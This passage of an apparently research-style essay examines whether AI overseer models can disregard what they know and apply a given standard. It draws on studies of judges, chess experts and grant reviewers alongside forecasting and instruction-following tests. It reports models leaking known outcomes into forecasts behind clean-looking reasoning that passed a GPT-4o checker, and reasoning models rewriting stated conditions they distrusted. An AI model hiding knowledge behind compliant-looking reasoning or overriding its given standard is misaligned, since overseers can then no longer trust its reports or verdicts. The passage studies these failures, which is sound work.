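US judges have to decide cases on the evidence in the record and disregard anything else they have heard. Some evidence rules exclude information that could mislead, while others exclude accurate information to protect something else, such as the confidentiality of talks between lawyers and clients. A judge applying the second kind of rule is in much the same position as an overseer with a false answer key, since both may be sure of a fact they aren't allowed to use.

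Courts can often prevent jurors from hearing inadmissible evidence, but judges usually have to see it before they can exclude it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested how well judges then ignore it. Some judges read only the basic facts of a case. Others read the same facts plus extra information that the law required them to disregard. The table compares these two groups, but where judges ruled on admissibility themselves, it omits those who admitted the information.

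| What the judges had to disregard | What they decided | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A private talk in which the plaintiff told his lawyer that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
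| The sexual history of a woman who reported an assault | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| An injured man's old convictions for fraud | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use against a drug offender | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| The drugs and gun that police found in a car | Accepted the grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession that police obtained after refusing the suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

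The information affected decisions in the first six rows, although the result for the fraud convictions was only marginally significant. In the film case, the judges had themselves ruled that the conversation was privileged, but the plaintiff still seems to have lost a good deal of support because of it. A few of the judges who saw the conversation added a note saying they would withdraw from the case. More experienced judges showed no sign of being better at resisting the information in any of the scenarios.

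A judge who hears damaging evidence might ignore the rule on purpose because she thinks justice requires it. Wistrich and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that it explains the results. The settlement demands are their best evidence, because no obvious idea of justice would lead judges to award less after a low demand and more after a high one. A more natural explanation is anchoring, in which people estimating a number start from one they have just seen and don't adjust far enough.

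In the last two rows, the judges did ignore the information. The confession included details that only the robber could have known, so the judges had strong grounds for believing the defendant guilty, yet they rarely convicted. However, the groups were small. The experiments had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of 10.

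Nobody knows why these two cases were different. A higher court would be likely to review both kinds of decision, which may have made the judges more careful. In the robbery case, they may have demanded stronger evidence than usual to make up for what they knew. In the search case, the officer searched mainly because he smelled what he believed was methamphetamine. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that some judges may routinely reject searches made on such grounds. If so, those judges would have reached the same decision whatever the police had found, without having to imagine how things had looked before the search.

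Jurors also have difficulty ignoring evidence. In 2006, Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies in which a total of 8,474 participants played jurors. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling participants to disregard it did not necessarily remove the effect. Participants sometimes complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

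Whether people can disregard information may depend on the reason they are given. Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that mock jurors respond to the grounds for excluding evidence rather than to the ruling itself. Jurors have reason to doubt a recording if they hear that it is unreliable, but not if they hear that the police obtained it illegally. Operators of AI overseers will often have only the second kind of reason to give. They can explain why they want a model to mark answers against a faulty answer key, but they can't honestly tell it that its knowledge of Australia's capital is unreliable.

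### Telling a model to forget the outcome

Forecasting researchers would like to test models on past events, since they would otherwise have to wait months or years for results. But a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Some researchers have therefore told models to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this simulated ignorance and compares it with true ignorance, where the event happened after the model's training data ended.

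The test used nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The researchers classed 201 as settled before any model's training data ended and 276 as settled after every model's training data ended. The main instruction to the models was to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If this instruction worked and the two sets of questions were equally hard, a model should forecast about equally well on both.

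Li and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models scored about 0.11 when they could have learned the outcome, compared with about 0.24 when they could not. The study's headline figure is the share of this gap that remains after the instruction:

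share remaining = (score when ignorant − score with instruction) ÷ (score when ignorant − score without instruction)

The share was 52%, so telling the models to ignore what they knew removed slightly less than half of their advantage.

On a rough estimate, knowledge moved the models' forecasts a third of the way to the truth without the instruction and a sixth of the way with it, rather than halfway. The estimate assumes that knowledge moves each forecast a fraction w of the way from what an ignorant model would say to the actual outcome, much as in the index for company earnings. The Brier score is then (1 − w)² times the ignorant model's score. With scores of 0.24 when ignorant and 0.11 without the instruction, w is about 0.32. The gaps that Li and colleagues report for different kinds of model imply a score of about 0.17 with the instruction, so w is about 0.16. These averages could also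 combine outcomes that the models remembered perfectly with others that they had never learned.

Differences in question difficulty don't seem to explain the gap. Human forecasters' predictions from the first two weeks on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions neither model could know about, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

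The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, compared with only 33% on politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues think this is because elections and wars receive so much coverage. Jeripity Venkata's results also suggest that models are worse at disregarding well-known facts than obscure ones.

### Clean reasoning and better reasoners

An operator who checks a model's reasoning can still miss these leaks. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning for anything they could have known only after the cutoff date. More than 98% of it passed, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge of the outcomes. The checker was reasonably reliable, agreeing with human reviewers on 94% of a sample of 36. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing scores instead of looking for leaks in the text.

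One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that similar conflicts suggested around 10% to 20%, but it forecast 4%. This is consistent with the model knowing the answer and giving respectable reasons for a number close to it. However, a well-informed person might also have said 4% in January 2023, so knowledge of the outcome leaking into forecasts can be detected only over many questions.

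Some of the leaks were explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing Turkey's and Hungary's ratification of its membership. Those ratifications came in March of that year, after the date beyond which the model was supposed to disregard what it knew. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a November 2024 report about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon. Li and colleagues had classed that question as one the models couldn't know about, although they list the model's training data as running to January 2025. If other questions had the same problem, the true gap would be larger than they report.

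The three reasoning models had slightly cleaner reasoning than the other six but a larger gap between the two sets of questions. With the instruction, the gap was 0.086 for the reasoning models and 0.064 for the others. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that because reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks compliant, it teaches models to build an acceptable argument for an answer they already know.

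These figures don't establish that reasoning models are worse at setting knowledge aside, because they may know more to begin with. Suppose that knowing the outcomes improves one model's score by 0.13 and another's by 0.17, and that the instruction removes half of each advantage. The remaining gaps would be 0.065 and 0.085, close to the actual gaps, even though both models followed the instruction equally well. The 52% figure accounts for this, but it is an average over all nine models. As with false answer keys, a better-informed model can end up further from the standard without being less willing to follow it.

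Another study, *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), found that reasoning models did much better. It tested whether a model would change its answer when the prompt set an earlier cutoff date. On plain facts, three models without reasoning training succeeded about 82.5% of the time. For example, with the date set to 1956, a model should say that women can't compete in Olympic shooting. On words whose meanings have changed, such as "TikTok" in 2010, they succeeded about 70% of the time. That figure probably overstates their success, because any definition that moved closer to the old meaning counted.

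The models succeeded only 19.2% of the time when they had to work out the consequences of not knowing something. In one question, the date is 2018 and the model has to predict when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. It should answer 2020, since it is supposed to disregard the pandemic that delayed them until 2021. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded on about 71% and 51% of these questions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, succeeded on 14% and 17%.

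DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the reasoning models in the forecasting study, so the difference between the two results need not come from the kind of model tested. The Olympics question offers a choice between 2020 and 2021, and a model can use the four-year cycle to work out which year an ignorant person would choose. A question about a ceasefire offers no such clue, and the model must give a probability anywhere between 0 and 1. It may be able to play the part of someone in 2023 and still give a forecast that is slightly too accurate.

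### Hazy memories of economic data

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University, found a less clear-cut kind of leak. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US economic growth figures and told it not to use data from later quarters. They then checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the next quarter's growth, meaning the difference between actual growth and professional forecasts.

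A simple comparison showed no relationship between the model's estimate for a quarter and growth in the next quarter. When Crane and colleagues controlled for growth in the current and previous quarters and for forecasters' expectations, a relationship appeared in two separate periods, but not over the full period from 1960 to 2024. From 1990 onwards, excluding 2020, the model's estimate for a quarter was about 0.16 percentage points higher when growth in the next quarter beat expectations by one percentage point. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

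They also asked the model to imagine that it was 5 p.m. on a given day and to name the latest month for which a statistic was available. They did this for 13 statistics on each day of the 60 weeks from January 2014. On 20.2% of days, the model usually named a month whose figure was not yet out for at least one of the statistics. When they told it to assume a release had happened if it was 51% sure, it was less likely to overlook new figures but more likely to name future ones.

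Some of these mistakes come from poor memory rather than a failure to ignore information. For example, the model assumed that the unemployment figure for December 2014 was already out, but it was released on 9 January, a week later than the usual timetable would suggest. A person with a good general knowledge of economic history could easily make the same mistake. An overseer that doesn't remember when information became available can't reliably leave it out, even if it tries to follow the instruction.

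### Why the knowledge gets through

Knowing an outcome seems to affect people partly by changing how they see other information. Diamond Shamrock's report noted that an acquisition had reduced its 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and should have less effect in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Camerer and colleagues suggest that a reader who knows this will find the remark important and assume that other readers did too. Covering up the final figure wouldn't undo that, because the reader has already decided which parts of the report matter.

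Something similar could happen in a model, but the studies measure only what it writes. There is better evidence that models blend different versions of the same fact. Governments publish an early estimate of economic growth and revise it later. When Crane and colleagues asked a model for the early figure, its answers were best described as a mixture of about 66% early and 34% revised figures. When they asked for the revised figure, the mixture was about 59% revised and 41% early. They point out that much of a model's training text doesn't make clear when it was written or which version of a figure it refers to. A model may therefore have no separate memory of what people knew at the time.

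People and models may make the mistake in different ways, even though these mixtures resemble the index for company earnings. The students had just read both the report and the result, and knew exactly which number to ignore. A language model has to separate earlier from later knowledge in material it learned all together.

### Taking the information away

Courts can't make a judge forget a settlement demand, so Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle the settlement talks and another the trial, though both then have to learn the case. With a model, the operator can delete the demand from the prompt and run it again, and nothing carries over from the first run unless someone saved it. A monitor judging whether an agent acted reasonably could receive the agent's records only up to the point when it acted, and so never learn about the deleted files.

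The operator can also run both versions and see how much the extra information changes the verdict in that case. Wistrich and colleagues could only compare different groups of judges, because a judge who had read the longer version would already know the extra information when answering the shorter one.

None of this works for knowledge a model gained in training. Researchers don't have a second copy of the model that is identical except for not knowing a particular outcome, so Li and colleagues had to compare different questions, or different models on the same questions. Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain date, but Crane and colleagues note that these are much smaller than commercial models and lack some of their abilities. An operator who needed an overseer that didn't know an outcome might therefore have to accept a less capable one. Li and colleagues tested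 only prompts, so their results don't rule out methods that change what a model has stored or how it chooses its words.

The experiments on people also match information in a prompt better than knowledge from training, because the judges had read about the settlement demand or the confession only minutes earlier. Courts don't expect judges to forget everything they have learned, and even let them rely on certain well-known facts without proof. Expertise built up over many years would be a closer human counterpart to what a model learns in training, and it may be harder or easier to set aside than something read minutes ago.

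### Ignoring a fact and applying a key

Setting a fact aside is different from applying an answer key that contradicts it. Suppose an overseer has to grade the answer "Melbourne" as if it didn't know the capital of Australia. It must work out what it would have believed, perhaps from the sizes of the cities or from how other countries choose their capitals, and its real knowledge could affect every step. If it instead has an answer key that lists "Melbourne", it only has to check that the two words match, which it can do while still believing that the capital is Canberra.

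This may be why some models can grade by false keys even though models struggle to act ignorant. GPT-5 followed nearly all the false entries in Lee and colleagues' test, while the closely related GPT-5.1 was among the reasoning models with larger gaps in the forecasting study. The tasks were too different to compare directly. But models in the study of prompted cutoffs also did far better when they could recall an older answer than when they had to work out what someone would have expected. The judges' success with the car search could have the same explanation if they were applying a rule of thumb.

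GPT-4o made mistakes when grading by a false answer key, even though the key supplied an answer to use in place of its own. A body of evidence usually supplies no such answer. An overseer checking whether a set of documents supports a claim may already know that the claim is true, and must then judge how convincing the documents would be to a reader who didn't. The studies of hindsight and simulated ignorance are more relevant to this work than the results with answer keys, and they give less reason to expect an impartial verdict.

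## Whether deeper expertise makes human judges more rigid

If people get worse at setting their knowledge aside as they gain expertise, that would support the pessimistic view of AI overseers. To make a forecast, we need to know whether the problem grows or shrinks between a competent expert and an outstanding one. Evidence that experts sometimes fail is not enough, because beginners fail too.

### A familiar checkmate

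In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all of which they could solve by the same long method. When he added puzzles that also had a much shorter solution, over 80% of the people missed it. He then gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised the long method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, or set effect, in which a familiar idea stops people from finding a better one.

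A few practice puzzles don't make anyone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), studied chess players, whose ratings measure skill precisely. The average rated player has 1500 points, and the standard deviation is 200. In the main position, White could force checkmate in five moves by "smothered mate", a sequence that young players learn early, or in three moves by a less familiar route. Players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, so that only the three-move win worked. A weaker group saw only this second version.

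| Skill level | Standard deviations above average | Players | Found the short win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
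| Class C | 0 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar checkmate was available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. The familiar idea lowered their performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win a game. The estimate is rough because the groups were small, and because the Candidate Masters and the Class C players they were compared with both scored zero.

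A second experiment gave a similar figure. Players looked for the best move in four positions, each with a good familiar move and a better unfamiliar one. International Masters and Grandmasters found the better move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. With the familiar move disabled, Class A, B and C players found it 91%, 66% and 47% of the time.

In the first experiment, everyone noticed smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who found it typically needed 7 to 10 seconds, and those who missed it gave up after 8 or 9, so the strongest players didn't succeed by trying harder. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players had the rarer pattern stored more firmly in memory, which let it come to mind in time.

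A third experiment tested whether experts could return to a plan they had just rejected. Twelve specialists in one chess opening saw a position where a standard plan worked, then one where the plan failed because a bishop was on a different square. In the last position, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five Grandmasters found it, and none of the seven weaker experts did. Most players mentioned the plan and dismissed it.

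The researchers conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility. Their success rates support this, and players below Candidate Master whom they tried informally on the first position all missed the short win too. But the pattern looks different if we measure how much the familiar checkmate, smothered mate, lowered each group's success rate. It could not lower the rate for Class C players, because none of them found the short win even without it. If no Class A player could have found the short win with smothered mate available, their rate would have fallen by 63 percentage points. The rate fell by 100 points for Candidate Masters, 82 for Masters and 50 for International Masters, and apparently not at all for Grandmasters. By this measure, the harm grows with skill up to Candidate Master and then shrinks.

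An overseer could follow the same curve, because its first gains in knowledge create new conflicts with a false key. Whether further learning helps or hurts could depend on how much the overseer already knows and how hard the task is. Difficulty made a difference in chess. On an easier fifth position, every Candidate Master found the better move, while fewer than half of the Class C players did.

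Other experts underestimated the problem. Twelve of them were shown both solutions to the first position and predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short win. In fact, 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters found it.

### Where the players looked

Eye movements show how the first idea gets in the way. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), by the same researchers, describes tracking Candidate Masters' eyes as they studied the two versions of the smothered mate position. Players who could see the familiar checkmate said they were searching for a shorter one, but they kept looking back at the squares used in the familiar one and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. Their reports were presumably sincere, which is a reason not to rely on a judge's own account of having considered the alternatives.

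The first idea also slowed experts down after it no longer worked. Experts who had already seen the position with smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the version without it, while similar players who had not seen the earlier position took 37. Jeripity Venkata's experiments found a similar effect in models, which were less willing to accept a contradicting sentence if they had already given their own answer.

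Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared 17 experts with 17 unrated club players. In one position, where the familiar move was good but not the best, the experts chose it as often as the club players did (eight of 17 in each group). Among the players who didn't choose it, the experts were much better at finding the best move. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked less at the familiar one, while the other eight kept looking at it, much as the club players did.

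In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert played it. Most novices avoided it too. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players search again because they see the move fail, and that they have no reason to when a move works. An overseer that overrides a false answer key gets no warning either, because its own knowledge supports the verdict.

### Changed rules and settled habits

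Chess players need more knowledge of the game to find the better move, whereas an overseer grading with a false answer key has to go against what it knows. Games with altered rules are therefore a better comparison for the overseer's task.

In a 1989 experiment that Bilalić and colleagues describe, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players play against a computer under new rules. Experts had more trouble than novices when the deep structure of the game changed, while novices were more disturbed by changes in how things looked. The experts' play declined more, but they still played the altered game better than the novices did, like the larger web-browsing agent whose success rate dropped furthest when it followed bad notes.

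Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts aren't experts. That is a fair criticism of the study as a test of expertise, but it makes the result more relevant to overseers. An operator who rewrites a policy also changes the rules, and wants the overseer to apply the new ones without falling back on old habits.

Other evidence that experience makes people rigid is less reliable. One well-known study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass, supposedly because of how they had learned to think about drinks. A more controlled replication found that people with this experience did better.

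Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, proposes a theory that could fit both kinds of result. He uses "cognitive entrenchment" to mean a high level of stability in a person's schemas, the organised knowledge they use to make sense of their field. Entrenchment depends on expertise, but also on the person's working environment and where they direct their attention, so an expert need not become inflexible. If the theory is right, an accountant who has applied the same tax code for 30 years should adapt to a new one less easily than an accountant who has worked in several countries. Dane argues about how to interpret earlier research and doesn't measure how strong any of these influences is. Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, proposes that pressure to perform also affects experts' flexibility, and that humility and a desire to learn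 can change this effect.

Feeling like an expert may make people more rigid, regardless of what they actually know. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) report six experiments in support of the earned dogmatism hypothesis. They argue that society allows experts to be dogmatic, so people become more closed-minded in situations that make them feel expert. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one of the experiments, in which participants read about a man called Jason and found his approach to politics more acceptable when the text presented him as an expert.

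The effect seems to depend on how researchers produce the feeling of expertise. When Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments in 2018, he found it with only some of the methods. Even a fully reliable effect would tell us little about how rigidity changes with knowledge, because the experiments varied how expert people felt, not how much they knew. But the effect does suggest an easy test for operators, who often begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. They could remove that line and see whether the model follows a false answer key more closely.

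### Experts who judge other people's work

Grant reviewers have a job much like an overseer's, and their knowledge of a field usually comes with opinions about which work in it deserves money. Danielle Li, an economist, tried to separate the two at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In her model, U is the value of spending the money on something else. A reviewer with no personal stake recommends an application if they expect its quality to exceed U. A reviewer who also gains an amount B from seeing their own area funded recommends an application in that area if

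expected quality > U − B

A reviewer who knows the area estimates quality more accurately, which helps strong applications and hurts weak ones. Bias lowers the threshold for recommending either kind. If the bias is too large, the committee can learn nothing from the recommendation.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) uses data on almost 100,000 grant applications and the names of the reviewers present when committees discussed them. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. She measured an application's quality by citations to papers on the proposed work, which applicants often published even when they didn't get the grant. To isolate the effect of relatedness, she compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but differed in how many of those members were permanent and so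 had more influence.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same increase as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would have produced. But committees were also better at recognising good applications when a permanent member worked in the area. The correlation between their assessments and application quality was more than 50% higher. Treating related applicants as unrelated would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), reports only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. Li also points out, in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that favouritism towards familiar work may discourage newcomers from entering the field.

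Reviewers elsewhere have shown the opposite bias. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a real grant competition at a US medical school, in which 142 researchers each scored 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random and with names removed. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest pairings scored about 1.1 points lower than the most distant on a 10-point scale, enough to move a proposal more than 30 places in the ranking on average. Very novel proposals also scored lower.

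Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more faults in work they understand well. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and the closest experts' rankings seemed more informative than averages over larger, less expert groups. The NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and had a stake in their area's funding, which may be why they were more generous to work in their own area. In both studies, closeness to a subject affected both how generous reviewers were and what they could detect. A knowledgeable overseer might likewise be harsher in the subjects it knows best, even if its rubric sets the same standard for all of them.

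The best evidence on how judging changes with expertise comes from Italy, where academics need a national qualification before a university can promote them. The system draws committee members by lot from professors who volunteer, so some candidates happen to face more distinguished judges than others. *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees* (Makany and Zinovyeva, 2026) used records of about 60,000 applications. Replacing an average member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger cut a candidate's chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 37%. Stronger committees also gave more weight to the impact of a candidate's publications and less to their number.

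The candidates these committees passed went on to earn more citations, and those they rejected earned fewer, so the committees were choosing better and not just being stricter. The distinguished members also influenced their colleagues, who became stricter and wrote longer reports. The rules let committees decide how to define and apply the criteria, so no committee was overriding a standard. Still, better-informed judges used their discretion to apply different criteria, and the outcome was good because the goal was to find the best researchers rather than the longest lists of papers. For an operator who wanted to count papers, the most accomplished committee would have done a worse job.

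### Training in applying rules

Lawyers get practice in following a rule to a conclusion they may dislike, which chess players and grant reviewers mostly don't. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether this protects lawyers' judgment from their political opinions in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016). They gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public problems about how to read ambiguous statutes, with details designed to appeal to one side or the other. The public's answers divided according to their cultural outlook, and the students' nearly as much. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not, even though the judges were divided on issues such as climate change.

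The professionals were more impartial than the students here, which is encouraging. But this conflicts with the war crimes experiment, in which sympathy for the defendant swayed federal judges but not students. Wistrich and colleagues also found no sign that more experienced judges were better at ignoring inadmissible evidence. Perhaps legal training teaches people to recognise a political opinion as irrelevant, while a remorseful defendant or a large settlement demand can affect them without seeming like an opinion. The studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

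If this is right, professional detachment is a skill that works against the influences people have practised resisting. Knowing more law wouldn't automatically produce it, and a judge who can set politics aside could still be swayed by sympathy.

### From grandmasters to models

People who become experts gain knowledge and practice together. A Grandmaster has played thousands of games and lost some by relying on a familiar idea that was wrong. A new language model may have read far more about chess, law and medicine than its predecessor without any more practice at applying a standard it disagrees with. The chess results don't show how broader knowledge alone would affect a player, so the human evidence applies best to the parts of a model's training that resemble practice with feedback.

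This distinction fits the finding that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at marking by false science entries, even though the two models knew about the same amount of science. The chess curve also resembles PaLM's U-shaped trends on some tasks. But PaLM didn't recover on Redefine, so an overseer may not recover just by growing.

Broad knowledge could help in a different way. The best chess players looked beyond the familiar checkmate because they knew the alternative well. Similarly, a model that knows several countries' treatment guidelines can more easily apply the set that a rubric specifies. But this helps only with standards that somebody has used before. A false entry in an answer key is usually a mistake, so a model won't recognize it as an alternative standard, however much medicine or law it knows.

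Some human biases may have no close equivalent in models. Grant reviewers, for example, benefit when their field attracts money, but a model has no research funding at stake. The fault-finding in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment is more likely to carry over, because it seems to require only knowledge of the subject. Operators could test for it by having an overseer mark work of equal quality in subjects where its knowledge is strong and subjects where it is weak, then comparing its marks with those of human experts.

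## Whether reasoning, prompting or retraining keeps an overseer to its brief

If overriding is a lasting effect of knowledge, developers can reduce it only by building overseers that know less, but if it is a habit, they can change it without reducing the overseer's knowledge. One way to find out is to keep a model's weights fixed, so that its knowledge stays the same, and measure how much its behaviour varies.

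In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Changing only the phrasing of the question shifted the rate of memorised answers, such as "Warsaw", by up to 95 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the rate differed greatly between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

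Larger models gave memorised answers more often, partly because the smallest ones had never learned some of the facts. Training after pretraining lowered the rate by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-trained versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. A rate that varies this much in a single model can't depend on knowledge alone. The prompts didn't say which source to use, so giving a memorised answer wasn't disobedience.

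### Thinking about altered problems

The most discouraging results on reasoning come from familiar-looking problems. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a set of 84 maths problems and 80 logic puzzles by altering well-known ones so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, based on Fibonacci's breeding rabbits, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed this as trivial, changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and solved the usual puzzle.

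The researchers describe three patterns of failure:

- Interpretation overload: the model keeps finding new readings of a plain condition, and may switch between them.
- Input distrust: it decides that the condition must be a typing error or a mistranslation. One model did this with a statement that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem.
- Partial instruction attention: it follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones.

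Input distrust comes closest to an override, because the model processes the condition and rejects it. Distrusting input is also sensible when users make mistakes.

To distinguish this from misreading, Jang and colleagues had another model check whether the early reasoning reflected the altered condition. The table gives percentage accuracy on the attempts that passed. The competition problems come from AIME, a US maths contest.

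| Model | Puzzles, no thinking | Puzzles, thinking | Competition problems, no thinking | Competition problems, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 | 38.3 | 45.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66.2 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 65.9 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.4 | 58.6 | 50.5 |

Thinking lowered every score. It roughly halved the Qwen models' accuracy on puzzles but made almost no difference to Gemini's. The larger Qwen model's accuracy fell at least as much as the smaller one's. The losses seem to depend on how a company trains its models to reason, rather than being an inevitable result of thinking.

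Jang and colleagues also tried two remedies on Qwen3-32B. Stopping its thinking after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered competition problems from 33.3% to 53.7%, but lowered it on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. The other remedy was to tell the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. The best of three wordings raised accuracy on both sets, to 45.3% on the altered problems and 81.4% on the originals. These figures are rough because there were only 34 altered competition problems, but the same wording also raised accuracy by 12 points on the other altered maths problems without harming it on the originals. The researchers stress that the model still often fell back on familiar solutions. Even so, an operator could easily add a sentence telling an overseer that odd entries in its key are intentional.

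### Losing track of an instruction

A model can also break an instruction without objecting to it. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Gu and colleagues added one to three simple instructions, such as using no commas or answering in Chinese, to 420 maths problems. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every instruction in 50.7% of its responses. The figure was 43.8% for Qwen3-32B and 44.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

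The researchers then trained models to reason and measured how often they followed instructions. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 13.6% on maths tests and followed its instructions 16.0% of the time. After it learned from long worked examples, its maths score rose to 23.1%, but it followed instructions only 7.9% of the time. With reinforcement learning instead of those examples, it scored 28.4% in maths and followed instructions 10.5% of the time. When the reward included a small bonus for marking off the reasoning from the answer, it followed instructions 14.5% of the time and scored 24.8% in maths. The bonus did little for models that had already specialised in maths.

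Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's rate of following instructions rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. They also found that models followed instructions less often when they reasoned for longer. That comparison is weaker evidence, because harder problems need more reasoning and may interfere with following instructions in other ways.

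Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found no meaningful link between the length of a model's reasoning and how well it follows instructions, but they agree that reasoning draws attention away from instructions. On a test of simple instructions, asking for step-by-step reasoning made 13 of 14 models worse at following them. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. The researchers also looked inside some of the open models and found that they usually gave less weight to the words of the instruction when they wrote an answer after reasoning. The drop was larger where reasoning had worsened instruction-following.

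Reasoning helped these models produce a required format or use a rare letter a set number of times. It hurt when they focused on planning the content and neglected a word limit, or when they added a helpful explanation to a response meant to contain only a quotation. An overseer could make the second mistake by adding a point about accuracy to a rubric that concerns only style.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% on following instructions without reasoning and 57.7% with it. Having the model review its own answer raised the score to 74.3%. Reviewing lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score from 40.7% to 34.9%, so a model apparently needs some ability before it can correct itself. On a test with more complicated instructions, reviewing made most models worse. A separate classifier that decided when a model should reason gave steadier gains, but each model needed its own classifier.

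Operators may also want to control how an overseer reasons, for instance by telling it not to consider a known outcome. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonIF*, instructed open models on how to reason, including which language to use and how long to continue. Every model complied in fewer than 25% of cases. Extra training on synthetic examples raised the compliance of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 11% to 27%.

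### When thinking helps

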